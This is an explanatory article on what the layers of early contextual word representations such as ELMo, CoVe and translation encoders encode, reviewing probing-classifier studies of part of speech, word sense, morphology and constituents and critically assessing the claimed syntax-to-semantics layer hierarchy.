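# What the layers of early contextual word representations encode about language

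## Contextual word representations and how their layers are examined

Contextual word representations are vectors (lists of numbers) that a neural network computes for each occurrence of a word from the text around it. They came into wide use in 2018 with ELMo ("Embeddings from Language Models"), which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo is trained only to predict neighbouring words in plain text, and researchers soon asked what its layers encode as a result. They usually trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors of one layer and measured how well it predicted a grammatical or semantic label. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bottom layer encodes word form, the lower layers above it encode local syntax, and the layers towards the top encode longer-range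 semantics.

### Static and contextual vectors

Before 2018, most language-processing systems started from static word vectors. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe use statistics on which words occur near each other in a large body of text to give each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

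A single vector for every use of a word is limited because it mostly reflects the more common uses. For example, Peters and colleagues list "playing", "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer" among the ten nearest GloVe neighbours of "play". The list mixes verbs and nouns, is dominated by sport, and contains nothing from the theatre.

A contextual representation is specific to one occurrence of a word. "Deep contextualized word representations" illustrates this by taking the ELMo vector for "play" in a given sentence and finding the nearest occurrence elsewhere in a corpus. For a baseball player's "spectacular play", the nearest was "excellent play", in a sentence about a player's ability to hit. For a Broadway play, it was "a successful play", in a sentence about actors and their roles. These two hand-picked cases don't show how often the method gets the sense right, but they do show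 it separating two senses of "play", which a static vector cannot do because it is the same in every sentence.

### How ELMo computes its vectors

ELMo has three layers. Layer 0 represents a word without its context. The two layers above it are contextual, and each has two copies, one that processes the sentence from left to right and one that processes it from right to left.

Layer 0 builds a word's vector from its letters. It turns each character into a small vector and slides 2,048 filters along the word, each of which responds to some short run of characters, such as the ending "-ing". It keeps only each filter's strongest response, then uses two small layers and a linear projection to produce the word's vector. Since "play" always has the same four letters, its layer 0 vector is the same in every sentence. Because the input is letters rather than entries in a fixed vocabulary, ELMo also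 has a vector for words that never occurred in its training text.

The contextual layers are long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which process one word at a time. At each step, an LSTM combines the current word's vector with a state carried over from the previous step. It also keeps a separate memory cell. An input gate controls how much new information enters the cell, and a forget gate controls how much old information stays. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* that without such gates, information could easily vanish over many steps. ELMo's first LSTM layer receives the layer 0 vectors, and its second receives the output of the first. A residual connection also adds the first layer's output to the second's, so information encoded in the first layer can easily pass upward.

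Training consists of prediction in both directions, which makes ELMo a bidirectional language model, or biLM. At position $k$ the top left-to-right state feeds a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities over the vocabulary, and this yields a prediction of word $k+1$. The right-to-left copy predicts word $k-1$ from what follows it. For a sentence of $N$ tokens (words or punctuation marks) $t_1,\dots,t_N$, training adjusts the weights to maximise

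$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\log P_{\rightarrow}(t_k \mid t_{<k})+\log P_{\leftarrow}(t_k \mid t_{>k})\Big].$$

Here $t_{<k}$ are the tokens before position $k$, $t_{>k}$ are the tokens after it, and $P_{\rightarrow}$ and $P_{\leftarrow}$ are the probabilities that the left-to-right and right-to-left copies assign. The two directions share the weights of layer 0 and the softmax, but each has its own LSTM weights. The formula has no term for grammar or meaning. The training text was the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has about 30 million sentences, mostly from news. The sentences are shuffled, so there is nothing useful to learn across sentence boundaries.

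After ten passes through this text, the average perplexity of the two directions was 39.7. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about each word, and a value of 40 corresponds to an even choice among 40 words. Peters and colleagues had halved the dimensions of a stronger language model, which had a perplexity of 30.0, so that ELMo would take less computation to use.

To get one vector per word and layer, ELMo writes the two directional states one after the other:

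$$\mathbf{h}_{k,j}=[\overrightarrow{\mathbf{h}}_{k,j};\overleftarrow{\mathbf{h}}_{k,j}].$$

A contextual layer represents each word as a vector of 1,024 numbers, 512 from each direction. The two halves never interact inside the network. One half of the vector for "play" depends on the sentence up to and including "play", and the other depends on "play" and everything after it.

What remains is to combine the layers, and ELMo does this with a scalar mix:

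$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_{j=0}^{L}s_j\,\mathbf{h}_{k,j}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of contextual layers (two in ELMo), the weights $s_j$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma$ is a single number that rescales the result. A system for another task, such as question answering, takes $\mathrm{ELMo}_k$ as an extra input for each word and learns its own $s_j$ and $\gamma$, while the biLM's parameters stay fixed. Setting $s_L=1$ gives the top layer alone, which earlier work used.

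Peters and colleagues compared these options on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 80.8 without ELMo to 84.7 with only the top layer, 85.0 with a near-equal average of all layers, and 85.2 with freely learned weights. Most of the gain therefore comes from using a contextual vector at all. Mixing the layers adds only half a point, but the same pattern appeared on both other tasks in the comparison, which suggests that the lower layers hold information that a task model cannot get as easily from the top layer.

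### Other encoders

Recurrence is one of several ways to bring context into a vector. A gated convolutional network computes the vector at each position from a fixed window of positions. In the version of Dauphin and colleagues a layer has the form

$$\text{output}=A\otimes\sigma(B),\qquad A=F*X+b,\qquad B=G*X+c,$$

where $X$ holds the layer's input vectors, $*$ slides a learned filter ($F$ or $G$) along the sequence, $b$ and $c$ are learned constants, $\otimes$ multiplies element by element and $\sigma$ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1. $A$ contains candidate values, and $\sigma(B)$ is a gate that lets through a fraction of each. One layer covers only a few words. Stacking layers widens the window, though it always stays finite.

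Self-attention is the core of the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Attention Is All You Need* as an architecture without recurrence or convolution. According to the survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021), the network takes the dot product of a "query" vector at one position with a "key" vector at every position. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the position's new vector is a weighted sum over the whole sequence. Each position can therefore draw on a distant word as directly as on an adjacent one. When the network predicts the next word, a mask blocks all later positions.

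Probing studies often examine four more networks. The oldest is CoVe, short for "context vectors". McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (*Learned in Translation*, 2017) trained a two-layer bidirectional LSTM as part of an English-to-German translation system, with GloVe vectors as input, and reused the LSTM's outputs as contextual representations. Training CoVe therefore requires translated sentence pairs, about 7 million for its largest version, whereas ELMo can be trained on text alone.

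GPT, from OpenAI, is a 12-layer Transformer that predicts the next token from the tokens to its left. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then adjusted all its weights again for each task, a step called fine-tuning. GPT-2 has the same training objective, but the model and its training set are larger. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports 1.5 billion parameters and a training set of 8 million web pages.

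Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced BERT, a Transformer of 12 or 24 layers in which every position attends to both sides at every layer. Plain next-word prediction doesn't work for such a network, because information about the word to be predicted would reach its position through its neighbours. Devlin and colleagues therefore select 15% of the tokens at random and train the network to recover them. They replace 80% of the selected tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leave the other 10% unchanged. They don't mask every selected token because the marker never occurs when people later use the network. BERT is also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. GPT and BERT both split rarer words into pieces, and their layer 0 is a learned table of vectors for these pieces, not a character network.

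### The labels

Linguists describe a sentence, such as "The critic from Boston praised the play because it surprised her," at several levels. Most of the labels in the probing studies come from corpora that people have annotated at one or more of these levels.

| Task | What the label describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The grammatical class of a word | "praised" is a verb, "play" a noun |
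| Constituents | The kind of phrase that a run of words forms | "the play" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical relation of a word to the word it depends on | "critic" is the subject of "praised" |
| Named entities | The kind of thing a name refers to | "Boston" is a location |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | The critic does the praising, the play receives it |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "it" and "the play" do, "it" and "Boston" do not |
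| Word sense | Which dictionary meaning a word has | "play" is a work for the stage, not a move in a game |

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses all of these tasks except word sense and adds two finer semantic ones. One is labeling semantic proto-roles, which are separate yes-or-no properties of a participant in an event, such as whether Mary, in "Mary pushed John", is aware of what she is doing. The other is relation classification, which means identifying the real-world relation between two things, such as pressure in a pipe causing a burst.

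Part of speech, constituents and dependencies count as syntax, and semantic roles, coreference and word sense as semantics. A phrase can keep its semantic role when its dependency changes. The door is the object in "She opened the door" and the subject in "The door opened", but it is the thing that opens in both. Subjects are agents often enough, though, that a classifier with good syntactic information will get many roles right without any information about meaning. The tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A word's neighbours are usually enough to determine its part of speech, while "her" and "critic" in the example are nine words apart.

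### Probes

Belinkov (2021) describes the general form of the method in *Probing Classifiers*. Let $f$ be the network under study and $f_l(x)$ the vectors that its layer $l$ produces for a text $x$. A probe is a separate function $g: f_l(x)\mapsto\hat z$ that maps those vectors to a predicted label. The experimenter runs annotated sentences through $f$, stores the vectors from layer $l$, trains $g$ on some of them and tests it on the rest. The weights of $f$ stay frozen, so training the probe cannot add information to the vectors. Repeating this for each layer shows how well the label can be predicted at different depths.

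Many probes are linear. They multiply the vector by a matrix, add a constant for each label and choose the label with the highest score. With 45 part-of-speech tags and vectors of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while Peters and colleagues count 94 million in ELMo without its softmax. The reasoning is that such a small classifier can compute little itself, so if it succeeds, the vectors must already contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

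The approach is older than ELMo. Belinkov traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word vectors, and to a 2016 study in which Shi, Padhi and Knight asked how much syntax a translation network learns. Researchers have taken good accuracy to mean that the vectors are of high quality for the property, or that the information is readable in or extractable from them, often without defining these terms. Information theory offers a more exact interpretation, in which training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information $I(\mathbf z;\mathbf h)$, which is how much knowing the vector $\mathbf h$ reduces uncertainty about the label $\mathbf z$.

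A probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that reaches 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A probe could identify many parts of speech without any context, since "the", for example, is always a determiner. Researchers therefore train the same probe on context-free word vectors, and this lexical baseline measures how well it can do from the words alone. Another common comparison is a random encoder. Tenney and colleagues built theirs by keeping ELMo's layer 0 and replacing all the weights above it with random matrices, so that the architecture still combines information from neighbouring words, but not in a way learned from training. Even with both comparisons, a probe may have memorised its training labels, or may recover information that the network never uses.

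### The layered claim

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* gives the fullest version of the claim. In it, Peters and colleagues studied biLMs of three architectures. They argue that layer 0 encodes almost only word form. Above it, the best layer for part of speech is at or below the best layer for constituents, which is at or below the best layer for coreference, and the topmost layers specialise in predicting the next word. They liken this to the way image-recognition networks learn a hierarchy of visual features, and conclude that biLMs "independent of architecture" learn more about the structure of language than people had appreciated. That conclusion rests on three propositions, about presence, order and origin, and any of them could be false even if others were true.

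The claim that word vectors contain grammatical information is informative only if a simple classifier can recover the label from the vectors of the few words concerned, and can do so better than from the lexical baseline. In a looser sense the information is always present, because a competent reader can work out a sentence's grammar from its words.

Order means that different kinds of information are easiest to recover at different depths. Showing it requires using the same probe at every layer, and the differences between layers can be slight. ELMo's two contextual layers differ by only half a percentage point on part of speech. It is also an open question what property the layers are ordered by. Peters and colleagues explain the order by how much context each task needs, since phrases need a wider context than single words and coreference needs a wider one still. If that is right, "syntax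 below, semantics above" may be partly a by-product of which tasks need distant words.

Origin means that training to predict words produced the structure. The lexical baseline can't test this, so the important comparisons are with the random encoder and with networks trained on something else. CoVe learned from translation, yet in the original ELMo paper's tests its lower layer was also better for part of speech and its upper layer better for word sense. Since this ordering appears under both kinds of training, it can't by itself be attributed to word prediction.

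## The first classifiers trained on single layers

Two years before ELMo, researchers found that different layers of translation systems encode different kinds of grammar. A neural translation system of that time had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into vectors with a stack of LSTM layers, and a decoder, which produced the translation from those vectors. The system trained only on sentences paired with their translations, without grammatical labels, so any grammar a probe could find in the encoder was a by-product of learning to translate.

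### Source syntax in translation encoders

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained two-layer systems to translate English into French and German. The decoder received only the encoder's final state, so that state had to summarise the whole sentence. They trained a linear probe on the 1,000 memory cell values of one layer at a time to predict five labels.

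Three of the labels describe a whole sentence: its voice (active or passive), its tense (past or not), and the phrases at the top of its tree, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The probe predicted these from the cells after the encoder had processed the last word. The other two labels describe a single word: its part of speech and the smallest phrase that contains it. The probe predicted these from the cells immediately after the encoder had processed that word, so the probe had no access to later words.

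In a first trial on voice, the probe reached 92.8% on 1,000 test sentences, while always answering "active" would have scored 82.8%. Shi and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network of the same design that only learns to reproduce its English input. On the autoencoder's vectors, the probe reached only 82.7%. Yet those vectors must contain the voice in some form, because the autoencoder's decoder can reproduce the sentence almost word for word, and Shi and colleagues point out that one could parse that output. So training on translation made voice much easier for a linear probe to recover, and the architecture alone can't explain this, since both networks share it.

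The lower layer gave better scores for both word labels, and the upper layer for the sentence labels, especially tense. Shi and colleagues concluded that local features tend to stay in the lower layer, while more global, abstract information tends to go to the upper one. All five labels are grammatical, however, so the experiment compared words with sentences and did not test semantics. The probe also took its input from different positions for the word labels and the sentence labels.

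A harder test was to recover the whole constituent tree. Shi and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to write out the tree as a string of brackets. F1, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct phrases, was 79.3 for the English–French encoder and 80.3 for the English–German one. The autoencoder scored 59.4, and a network trained for parsing from the start scored 89.6. These scores cover only the trees with the right number of words, which was fewer than half of the 2,416 test sentences for both translation encoders. The average number of edits needed to correct a tree, which covers nearly all the sentences, gives a similar ranking, with about 17 or 18 for the translation encoders and 31 for the autoencoder. Because the new decoder is a powerful network trained on millions of parsed sentences, Shi and colleagues relied on comparisons between encoders rather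 than absolute scores.

The extracted trees were weakest where one wrong part of speech disrupted the structure around it. For example, a tree that labels "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition loses a whole prepositional phrase. Such errors were more than 16 times as common as in the trained parser's trees. A follow-up, *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), reports that a conventional grammar-based parser was less accurate overall than the recurrent networks but often did well on sentences where the networks did badly. This suggests that recurrent encoders systematically miss some kinds of syntax.

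### Word structure and word meaning

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) turned to languages whose words change form more than English words do. They studied morphology, the internal structure of words, including endings for case, number and tense. They trained two-layer systems to translate TED talks, mostly into English. These systems had attention, so at every step the decoder took a weighted average of the encoder's states for all the source words. The probe had one hidden layer. A linear probe, which is less powerful, gave lower scores but similar trends.

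| Source language and label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, part of speech | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French, part of speech | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech, part of speech | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| German, full morphology | 87.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |

Layer 1 scores highest in every row, 0.1 to 1.3 points above layer 2. (The printed Czech scores for a version with character input are higher for layer 2, but they disagree with another table in the same paper, so this is probably a mistake.) Adding the second layer still improved translation. Belinkov and colleagues inferred from this that the higher layer focuses more on meaning, but they hadn't tested any semantic labels.

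The choice of input affected accuracy much more than the choice of layer did. On hand-annotated Arabic, part-of-speech accuracy was 80.3% when each word had its own learned vector and 93.7% when the network built the vector from the word's characters. Using characters helped most with words that never occurred in the training text. Arabic writes "the" as a prefix and often marks plurals with a suffix, so a word's letters provide a lot of information about its part of speech. ELMo's layer 0 also works from characters, which may explain some of its success at tagging.

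One result from the decoder also bears on the claim that the top layers specialise in predicting the next word. In the English–Arabic system, a probe trained on the state just before the softmax identified the current word's part of speech 86.7% of the time, but the next word's only 43.9% of the time. At least in that decoder, the top layer still held more information about the word it had just received than about the next one, and Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the next word is predicted mostly in the softmax itself.

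Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) added the missing test of meaning in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*. They used semantic tags, a set of 66 labels that capture distinctions part-of-speech tags don't. "Herself" is a pronoun both in "Sarah bought herself a book" and in "Sarah herself bought a book", but its semantic tag is reflexive in the first and emphatic in the second. Every word gets one part-of-speech tag and one semantic tag, so this comparison is between two properties of words, whereas Shi and colleagues compared properties of words with properties of sentences.

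The encoders had four layers and were trained on two million English sentences from United Nations documents, with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. The table gives accuracy for both left-to-right and bidirectional encoders, averaged over the five target languages.

| Encoder and label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, part of speech | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
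| Left-to-right, semantic tag | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Bidirectional, part of speech | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Bidirectional, semantic tag | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The averages follow the expected order, with part of speech best at layer 1 and semantic tags best near the top. But they rise by four to nine points from layer 0 to layer 1, and differ by at most 1.1 points among the contextual layers. The best layer for part of speech also depends on the target language. In the left-to-right encoders, it was layer 1 when the system translated into Arabic, Russian or Chinese, and layer 4 for Spanish or French. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that Spanish and French are closer to English, so their parts of speech match it better and stay useful in higher layers, but this is a guess based on only five languages.

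The part-of-speech scores also look less impressive beside a good baseline. Giving each word the tag it most often had in the training data scores 91.95%, about the same as the left-to-right encoder's best layer. Belinkov and colleagues note that the earlier translation studies had compared their probes with a much weaker baseline, which gives every word the most common tag overall. For semantic tags, the same per-word baseline scores only 82.0%, and the contextual layers add about six points in the left-to-right encoders and up to ten in the bidirectional ones.

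Among the semantic tags, those for discourse relations improved most from layer 1 to layer 4. These tags distinguish an "and" that joins two clauses from an "and" that joins two words, or a comma that introduces an apposition ("Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad") from an ordinary comma. Telling them apart requires a fair amount of the surrounding sentence. Layer 1 was better for words such as "must" and "not", which are few and mostly unambiguous, so a classifier can memorise them. Tags for types of names didn't improve significantly at layer 4 either. The upper layer thus helped most where the label depended on distant words, which fits the explanation by width of context better than a division between syntax and semantics.

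A later, larger study, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), used a linear probe on four-layer encoders and again found that layer 1 was best for morphology. But for identifying the syntactic dependency between two words, such as subject or object, the top layer was best for every source language except French, where layer 3 was. Joining the vectors from all four layers worked better than any single layer, so the information was spread across the network.

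Belinkov and colleagues also tested untrained encoders with random weights. On dependencies, the trained translation encoders improved with each layer, while the untrained ones got worse after layer 1. Autoencoders, which learn to copy their input, also improved with depth but stayed below the translation encoders. The improvement with depth therefore comes from training, and learning to translate produces better vectors for classifying dependencies than learning to copy.

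### The two tests on ELMo

Peters and colleagues applied the method to a language model in the original ELMo paper. They tested each of ELMo's two contextual layers on part of speech and word sense, and did the same with CoVe, the translation encoder.

*Deep contextualized word representations* tested for part of speech by training a linear classifier on vectors from a single ELMo layer, using hand-annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank. The first layer reached 97.3% accuracy and the second 96.8%. Dedicated tagging systems of the time scored between 97.3% and 97.8%, so a linear classifier on frozen vectors was close to the best specialised networks. CoVe's two layers scored 93.3% and 92.8%.

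The test of word sense works differently, and it is easiest to follow with one word. Suppose the task is to find the sense of "play" in "The critic praised the play". The reference material is SemCor, a corpus in which annotators have marked words with their senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Among the senses of "play" are a work for the stage and a move in a game. The procedure has four steps:

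1. Run ELMo over SemCor and store the vector of every marked word from one chosen layer $j$.
2. For each sense $s$, average the vectors of its occurrences. If $O_s$ is the set of those occurrences and $\mathbf h_{i,j}$ is the vector of occurrence $i$ at layer $j$, the average is

$$\mathbf m_{s,j}=\frac{1}{|O_s|}\sum_{i\in O_s}\mathbf h_{i,j}.$$

3. Run ELMo over the new sentence, take the vector for "play" from the same layer, and choose the sense whose average is nearest. If the vector lies closer to the average for stage works than to the average for moves in a game, the answer is the stage work.
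4. If the word never occurs in SemCor, choose the first sense that WordNet lists for it.

The baseline uses only step 4 and gives every word its first WordNet sense, which is usually the most common one.

| Vectors | Part of speech, accuracy | Word sense, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 67.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.8 | 69.0 |
| CoVe, layer 1 | 93.3 | 59.4 |
| CoVe, layer 2 | 92.8 | 64.7 |
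| First WordNet sense | – | 65.9 |

On word sense, ELMo's second layer had an F1 of 69.0, about a point below the 70.1 of the best dedicated system in the comparison. Most of ELMo's score doesn't depend on context, since a baseline that ignores context already reaches 65.9. Layer 1 improves on that baseline by 1.5 points and layer 2 by 3.1, about twice as much.

CoVe falls below the baseline at both layers, but its vectors may still contain information about sense. The procedure ignores how common each sense is, so a sense with one example in SemCor gets the same weight as one with hundreds, while the baseline benefits from frequency on every word. The procedure also hides some of the difference between layers, because every layer of every network gives the same answer for a word that is missing from SemCor or occurs there in only one sense.

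Neither test includes a score for layer 0. This hardly matters for word sense, because a context-free vector can't separate a word's senses, but it does matter for part of speech. In Belinkov and colleagues' semantic-tag study, giving each word its most frequent tag had scored 91.95% on the same treebank, little more than a point below CoVe's better layer. ELMo scores well above that baseline, but these results don't separate how much of its advantage comes from context and how much from the spelling of words.

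### How much two tasks and two layers can show

A classifier trained on ELMo's first layer mislabels the part of speech of 27 words in a thousand, and one trained on the second layer mislabels 32. The figures for CoVe are 67 and 72. Switching from CoVe to ELMo thus removes 40 errors per thousand words, while switching from the second layer to the first removes five. Both of ELMo's contextual layers encode part of speech very well, so saying that "syntax is in the first layer" greatly exaggerates the difference between them.

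The difference of five errors per thousand words is probably not an accident of the test sentences. If Peters and colleagues used the standard test set of about 54,000 words, the difference is about 270 words, with a standard error of roughly 0.1 percentage points. But that calculation treats each word as independent, and it doesn't cover how much the difference would vary if someone retrained ELMo from another random start. The best evidence that the direction of the difference is stable is that CoVe, a separate network, has the same gap.

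The ranking of the two layers flips between the tasks, so neither layer is simply better in general. The flip doesn't show which property of the tasks is responsible, though, because part of speech and word sense differ in more than being syntactic and semantic. The parts of speech are a few dozen categories shared by the whole vocabulary, while each word has its own senses, many of them with few examples. Word sense may also depend on more distant words. And with two tasks and two layers, there are only four possible outcomes for which layer does better on each task, so a network whose layers differed at random would produce the predicted outcome a quarter of the time.

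The two scores are also measured differently. The tagging test trains a classifier, which can give large weights to whatever in the vector is useful for part of speech and ignore the rest, while the sense test uses distances between vectors, to which every number contributes. If layer 1 separated the two senses of "play" clearly along a few directions, but its vectors varied much more with the word's grammatical role, distances would mostly reflect grammar. Layer 1 would then score poorly on the sense test, even though a trained classifier could pick out the right directions. The 1.6-point advantage of layer 2 therefore shows that sense has more influence on distances there, but not that layer 2 contains more information about sense.

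Belinkov and colleagues' semantic-tag study comes closest to a matched comparison, because it used the same kind of classifier for both labels. Besides four-layer encoders, it tested encoders with two layers, like ELMo. On these, the classifiers scored 92.7% for part of speech at both layers, and 88.5% for semantic tags at the first layer and 88.7% at the second. With the same method for both labels, the flip almost disappears. ELMo might still behave differently, because these were left-to-right translation encoders and semantic tags are much coarser than dictionary senses. But the result suggests that two layers are too few to show much of an order.

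Peters and colleagues later tested deeper and non-recurrent biLMs on more tasks. However, it remains unclear what a probe's accuracy means, however many layers are tested. Even the ranking of ELMo's two layers on part of speech reverses when researchers subtract the probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

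## Recurrent, convolutional and self-attention encoders compared

ELMo has only two contextual layers, and both are LSTMs. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters and colleagues trained three more biLMs: a deeper LSTM, a Transformer and a gated convolutional network (CNN). If word prediction by itself produces a hierarchy of linguistic information, the hierarchy should appear in all of them, even though they incorporate context very differently. An LSTM compresses all the earlier words into a fixed-size state, whereas a Transformer or a deep CNN can draw on earlier words directly.

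### Four networks of similar perplexity

All four networks were trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark and produce vectors of 1,024 numbers at every contextual layer. Unlike BERT, the Transformer here has a separate copy for each direction.

| Network | Contextual layers | Perplexity | Parameters in contextual layers | Parameters including layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (the original ELMo) | 2 | 39.7 | 76 million | 94 million |
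| LSTM | 4 | 37.5 | 151 million | 153 million |
| Transformer | 6 | 40.7 | 38 million | 56 million |
| Gated CNN | 16 | 44.5 | 67 million | 85 million |

Peters and colleagues wanted to compare networks that predict words about equally well, but their networks are only roughly matched. The CNN's perplexity is almost a fifth higher than the 4-layer LSTM's, and the Transformer has only a quarter of that LSTM's contextual parameters. Depth and training settings also vary along with architecture, and each network has only one training run. Architecture is therefore only one of several possible reasons why one network scores higher than another. A pattern that all the networks share is more informative because it holds despite these differences, though it could still come from something they have in common, such as the training text or the residual connections.

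Peters and colleagues began by comparing how well the encoders transferred to other tasks. In systems for four tasks, they replaced the GloVe vectors with a scalar mix of a biLM's layers. The tasks were semantic role labeling, constituency parsing, named entity recognition and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

| Word vectors | Entailment, accuracy | Semantic roles, F1 | Constituents, F1 | Named entities, F1 |
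|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated CNN | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

Every biLM beats GloVe on every task. On all but entailment, the worst biLM beats GloVe by more than the best biLM beats the worst. The LSTMs do best overall but are slow. The contextual layers of the 2-layer LSTM took 44 milliseconds to process a 20-word sentence, compared with 12 for the Transformer and 9 for the CNN, partly because the LSTM code was less optimised. The task scores come from mixtures of all the layers, so they show that each architecture produces useful vectors but not what any one layer encodes.

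### Word form at layer 0

Peters and colleagues tested layer 0 with word analogies, a standard test for static vectors. It suits layer 0, whose vectors don't depend on context either. A typical question is "bird is to birds as goat is to what?" *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes how to answer by arithmetic on the vectors:

$$\mathbf x = v(\text{birds})-v(\text{bird})+v(\text{goat}).$$

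The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with $\mathbf x$, excluding the three words in the question. The test set, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), has 10,675 syntactic and 8,869 semantic questions. Only the exact word counts as correct, so guessing scores close to zero.

The syntactic questions cover features such as plurals, superlatives and verb tenses, and can often be answered from spelling alone. To show this, Peters and colleagues built a vector from each word's letters by hashing all its sequences of one, two or three characters into 300 numbers. With these vectors, subtracting "bird" from "birds" leaves little more than the final "s", and adding that to "goat" gives something close to "goats". Spelling does not help with pairs such as "Oslo" and "Norway".

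| Vectors | Syntactic analogies, % | Semantic analogies, % |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Character hash | 72.3 | 0.5 |
| LSTM with 4 layers, layer 0 | 74.2 | 11.5 |
| Transformer, layer 0 | 87.1 | 48.8 |
| Gated CNN, layer 0 | 83.6 | 26.3 |

Layer 0 favours word form in all three networks, but the amount of other information it encodes differs a great deal between them. Peters and colleagues conclude that it encodes morphology "with little semantics", and their abstract calls it "exclusively morphological". Both descriptions are too strong, especially for the Transformer, whose layer 0 solves almost a hundred times as many semantic questions as the character hash and more than 60% as many as GloVe. The letters of "Oslo" don't reveal its country, so the character network must have learned the connection during training.

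The 4-layer LSTM's low analogy score may have nothing to do with recurrence. To save training time, Peters and colleagues gave it a smaller character network, with about 2 million parameters instead of 18 million. That difference could fully explain the low score, and it can't be ruled out by checking the 2-layer LSTM, which has the full-sized network, because that model's analogy scores are missing. The Transformer and the CNN use the same character network design, so the 22.5-point gap between them must come from how they were trained or from the contextual layers above.

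The "semantic" questions also test only a narrow range of meaning. According to *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations* (2014), they are analogies about places and family relationships, and more than half pair a capital with its country. A layer could place "play" close to "drama" and still fail nearly all of them. Failure is good evidence that a layer has little geographical knowledge in this form, but much weaker evidence that it has little information about meaning. Peters and colleagues also left layer 0 out of their other layer tests, so it can't be compared with the contextual layers on a common scale.

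### Parts of speech and phrases

For part of speech, Peters and colleagues again trained a linear classifier on each contextual layer, this time for the three deeper networks. Accuracy was highest at the LSTM's first layer (97.36%), the Transformer's second (97.35%) and the CNN's third (97.19%). It then fell slowly towards the top of each network, by 0.5 to 0.8 points in total. A classifier on GloVe vectors scored 88.61%.

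The CNN's exact peak means little, since layers 2, 3 and 4 are within 0.03 points of each other. The decline is more convincing because part-of-speech accuracy rises only once, by 0.01 points, in the 13 steps from layer 3 to layer 16. Accuracy is still 96.43% at the worst contextual layer in the comparison, so the upper layers lose very little part-of-speech information.

Testing for constituents requires a vector for a run of words, not just for one word. Peters and colleagues got the idea for theirs from a picture of the cosine similarities within a single sentence. At the lowest layer of the 4-layer LSTM, the words of a phrase such as "the new international space station" had similar vectors, and the vectors changed abruptly where a phrase ended. This suggested that the two ends of a span might be enough to represent it. If $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ are the vectors of a span's first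 and last words at a given layer, the span vector for that layer is

$$[\mathbf a;\ \mathbf b;\ \mathbf a\odot\mathbf b;\ \mathbf a-\mathbf b].$$

It joins the two vectors, their element-wise product ($\odot$) and their difference, which gives 4,096 numbers. For "praised the play", only the vectors for "praised" and "play" go into it directly, so any information about "the" has to come from the context those two vectors already include.

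The parser built on these vectors is very simple. A linear classifier considers every possible span separately (210 in a 20-word sentence) and predicts its phrase type, if any. Some of the predicted phrases will overlap in ways that no tree allows, so a second step resolves the conflicts to produce a valid tree. With the best single layer of each encoder, the parser reached an F1 of 80.8 for the LSTM, 79.2 for the Transformer and 78.6 for the CNN, compared with only 18.1 for GloVe vectors.

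Most of that gap comes from having any context at all. With GloVe, the span vector depends only on the two words at the ends. The noun phrase "the play" begins with "the" and ends with "play", and so does "the critic praised the play", so the classifier cannot tell them apart. GloVe vectors do far better in the full parser from the transferability comparison, reaching 91.8, because that parser has its own LSTM to add context. A random encoder would have been a more demanding baseline than GloVe. Without one, the test shows that phrase structure is easy to extract from the biLMs' vectors, but not how much of it comes from training.

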